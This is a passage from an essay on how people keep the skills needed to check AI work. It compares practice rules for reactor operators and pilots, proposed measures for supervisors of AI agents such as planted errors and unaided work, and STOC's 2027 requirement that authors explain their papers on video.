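Studies unrelated to AI provide better evidence that the effects of teaching people to check claims can last. Trattner cites two in which people learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, either at school or from a podcast, and the rules still helped them a year later. None of the AI trials had such a long follow-up. These results support teaching verification directly, at least where a few general rules cover most cases. Finding a fault in a program may depend more on knowing the particular language and system.

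No company will make its assistant less accurate in order to teach its customers. But a teacher could plant errors in an AI's answers, have students look for them, and then explain the ones they missed.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators of dangerous machinery have long made practice compulsory. Gan and Gan set out the American rules. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every licence holder takes an annual operating test and rehearses specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot may not fly passengers without having made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

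Under these rules, regular shifts help prevent out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity with the plant, but an operator could spend 56 quiet hours watching displays and practise very little. The yearly test and the rehearsals are closer to what she would have to do when something fails, including working out what has gone wrong.

The minimum number of landings required of pilots is low. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and Kirchner's simulator study had been landing about three times as often as required, yet about a quarter of them flew a manual approach outside the licence-test limits. Landings also do little to maintain the skill of navigating without the flight computer, which gave the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study the most trouble.

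Outside these minimums, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended manual flying but did not require it. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand during normal flights and in training, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skill.

Three years later, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined how the FAA was overseeing pilots' use of automation. The FAA had no process for making sure that pilots kept up their manual flying, and it was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. According to the Press Herald, only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring,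 the skill that automation was supposed to demand more of.

So the regulator had recommended for three years that pilots practice manual flying without knowing whether they did. The airlines' reluctance is understandable, because an airline pays for manual flying on every flight, while the benefit appears only in a rare emergency, perhaps after the pilot has moved to a competitor. A binding minimum solves part of this problem because every airline has to pay for the practice.

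It's hard to say how well the binding rules work, because all licensed operators have to follow them, so there is no comparison group. The rules are also written for people who have already learned the job. For students, the nearest equivalent is a supervised exam without AI, which at least gives them a reason to practise. The EU AI Act sets no minimum amount of practice for people who oversee AI.

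### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires, and they list more than 20 measures that developers and employers could adopt. They base some on experiments, such as Buçinca and colleagues', and a few on their own ideas. They haven't tested the full set on people who supervise agents. The table gives some of the main measures and a judgement of what each would mostly preserve.

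| Measure | What it involves | What it would mostly preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Independent judgement |
| Planted errors | Managers put known faults into the agent's work and see whether she catches them | Catching errors |
| Unaided work | She regularly does the underlying task without AI | Doing the task |
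| Rotation | She switches between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | Alertness, and some ability to do the task |
| Enforced breaks | She stops before she gets too tired to read carefully | Alertness |
| Role separation | Nobody approves work that they benefit from | Willingness to object |

About half of these deal with tiredness or motives, so they could help a competent reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but not one who never learned the subject. Regular unaided work, like Bainbridge's short spells of manual control, mainly helps people who already have the skill.

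Planted errors look the most useful for the oversight link because they both measure and exercise the ability to catch faults. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 changes a month, two of them faulty, and her manager plants faults in eight others. She then sees a fault in one change out of 20 instead of one in 100, and the manager learns how many of the planted faults she catches. If a colleague explains the ones she missed, she gets the feedback that Trattner's theory requires.

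However, an expert has to invent realistic faults and make sure they never reach customers. Reviewers may get better at spotting planted faults without getting better at spotting others. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to rate staff.

Developers would have to build some of these measures, and users may prefer products without them. Employers would pay for most of the rest. A team that works without AI one day in ten loses much of that day's output, while a rival that skips the practice can charge less. Gan and Gan's model implies that an employer who would have to pay for missed errors has a much stronger reason to adopt these measures than one whose customers would suffer the harm.

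### Explaining a paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started asking people to show that they understand work an AI may have done for them. Its programme committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee was worried about talks where the speaker couldn't answer basic questions.

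STOC therefore requires a video with every submission to its 2027 conference and treats a paper without one as withdrawn. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

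The committee also limited each author to five submissions and made all submissions public, with the authors' names. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. If the 99 committee members divided the videos among themselves and watched each one once, each member would spend between five and a half and eight and a half hours watching.

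The rule lets authors delegate a proof to an AI but gives them a reason to understand it afterwards. Authors do most of the extra work because they want the paper accepted, so the conference doesn't have to persuade an employer or a software company to pay for it. Most of the measures for supervisors of agents lack this advantage.

A recording is a weak test of understanding, however, because nobody can interrupt with a question. An author could rehearse an AI-written script until it sounded natural. Even an author who understands the idea of a proof may miss a mistake in one of its steps. Explaining a proof probably helps authors catch errors, since a step they can't explain is a good place to look, but the committee doesn't test for that.

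A little evidence suggests that students get better at explaining by practising it. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. After solving each problem, some wrote an explanation and got feedback on it from an LLM, some picked an explanation from a menu, and the rest went straight to the next problem. Writing explanations with feedback improved people's explanations on new kinds of problem. Explaining took up part of the hour, so a course that adopted this method would have to give up some problem-solving practice.

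The STOC committee calls its rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. Every author has to submit a video, so the committee will have no comparison group. It could learn more by asking a random sample of authors a few unscripted questions about their proofs and checking whether those who gave good talks also gave good answers.
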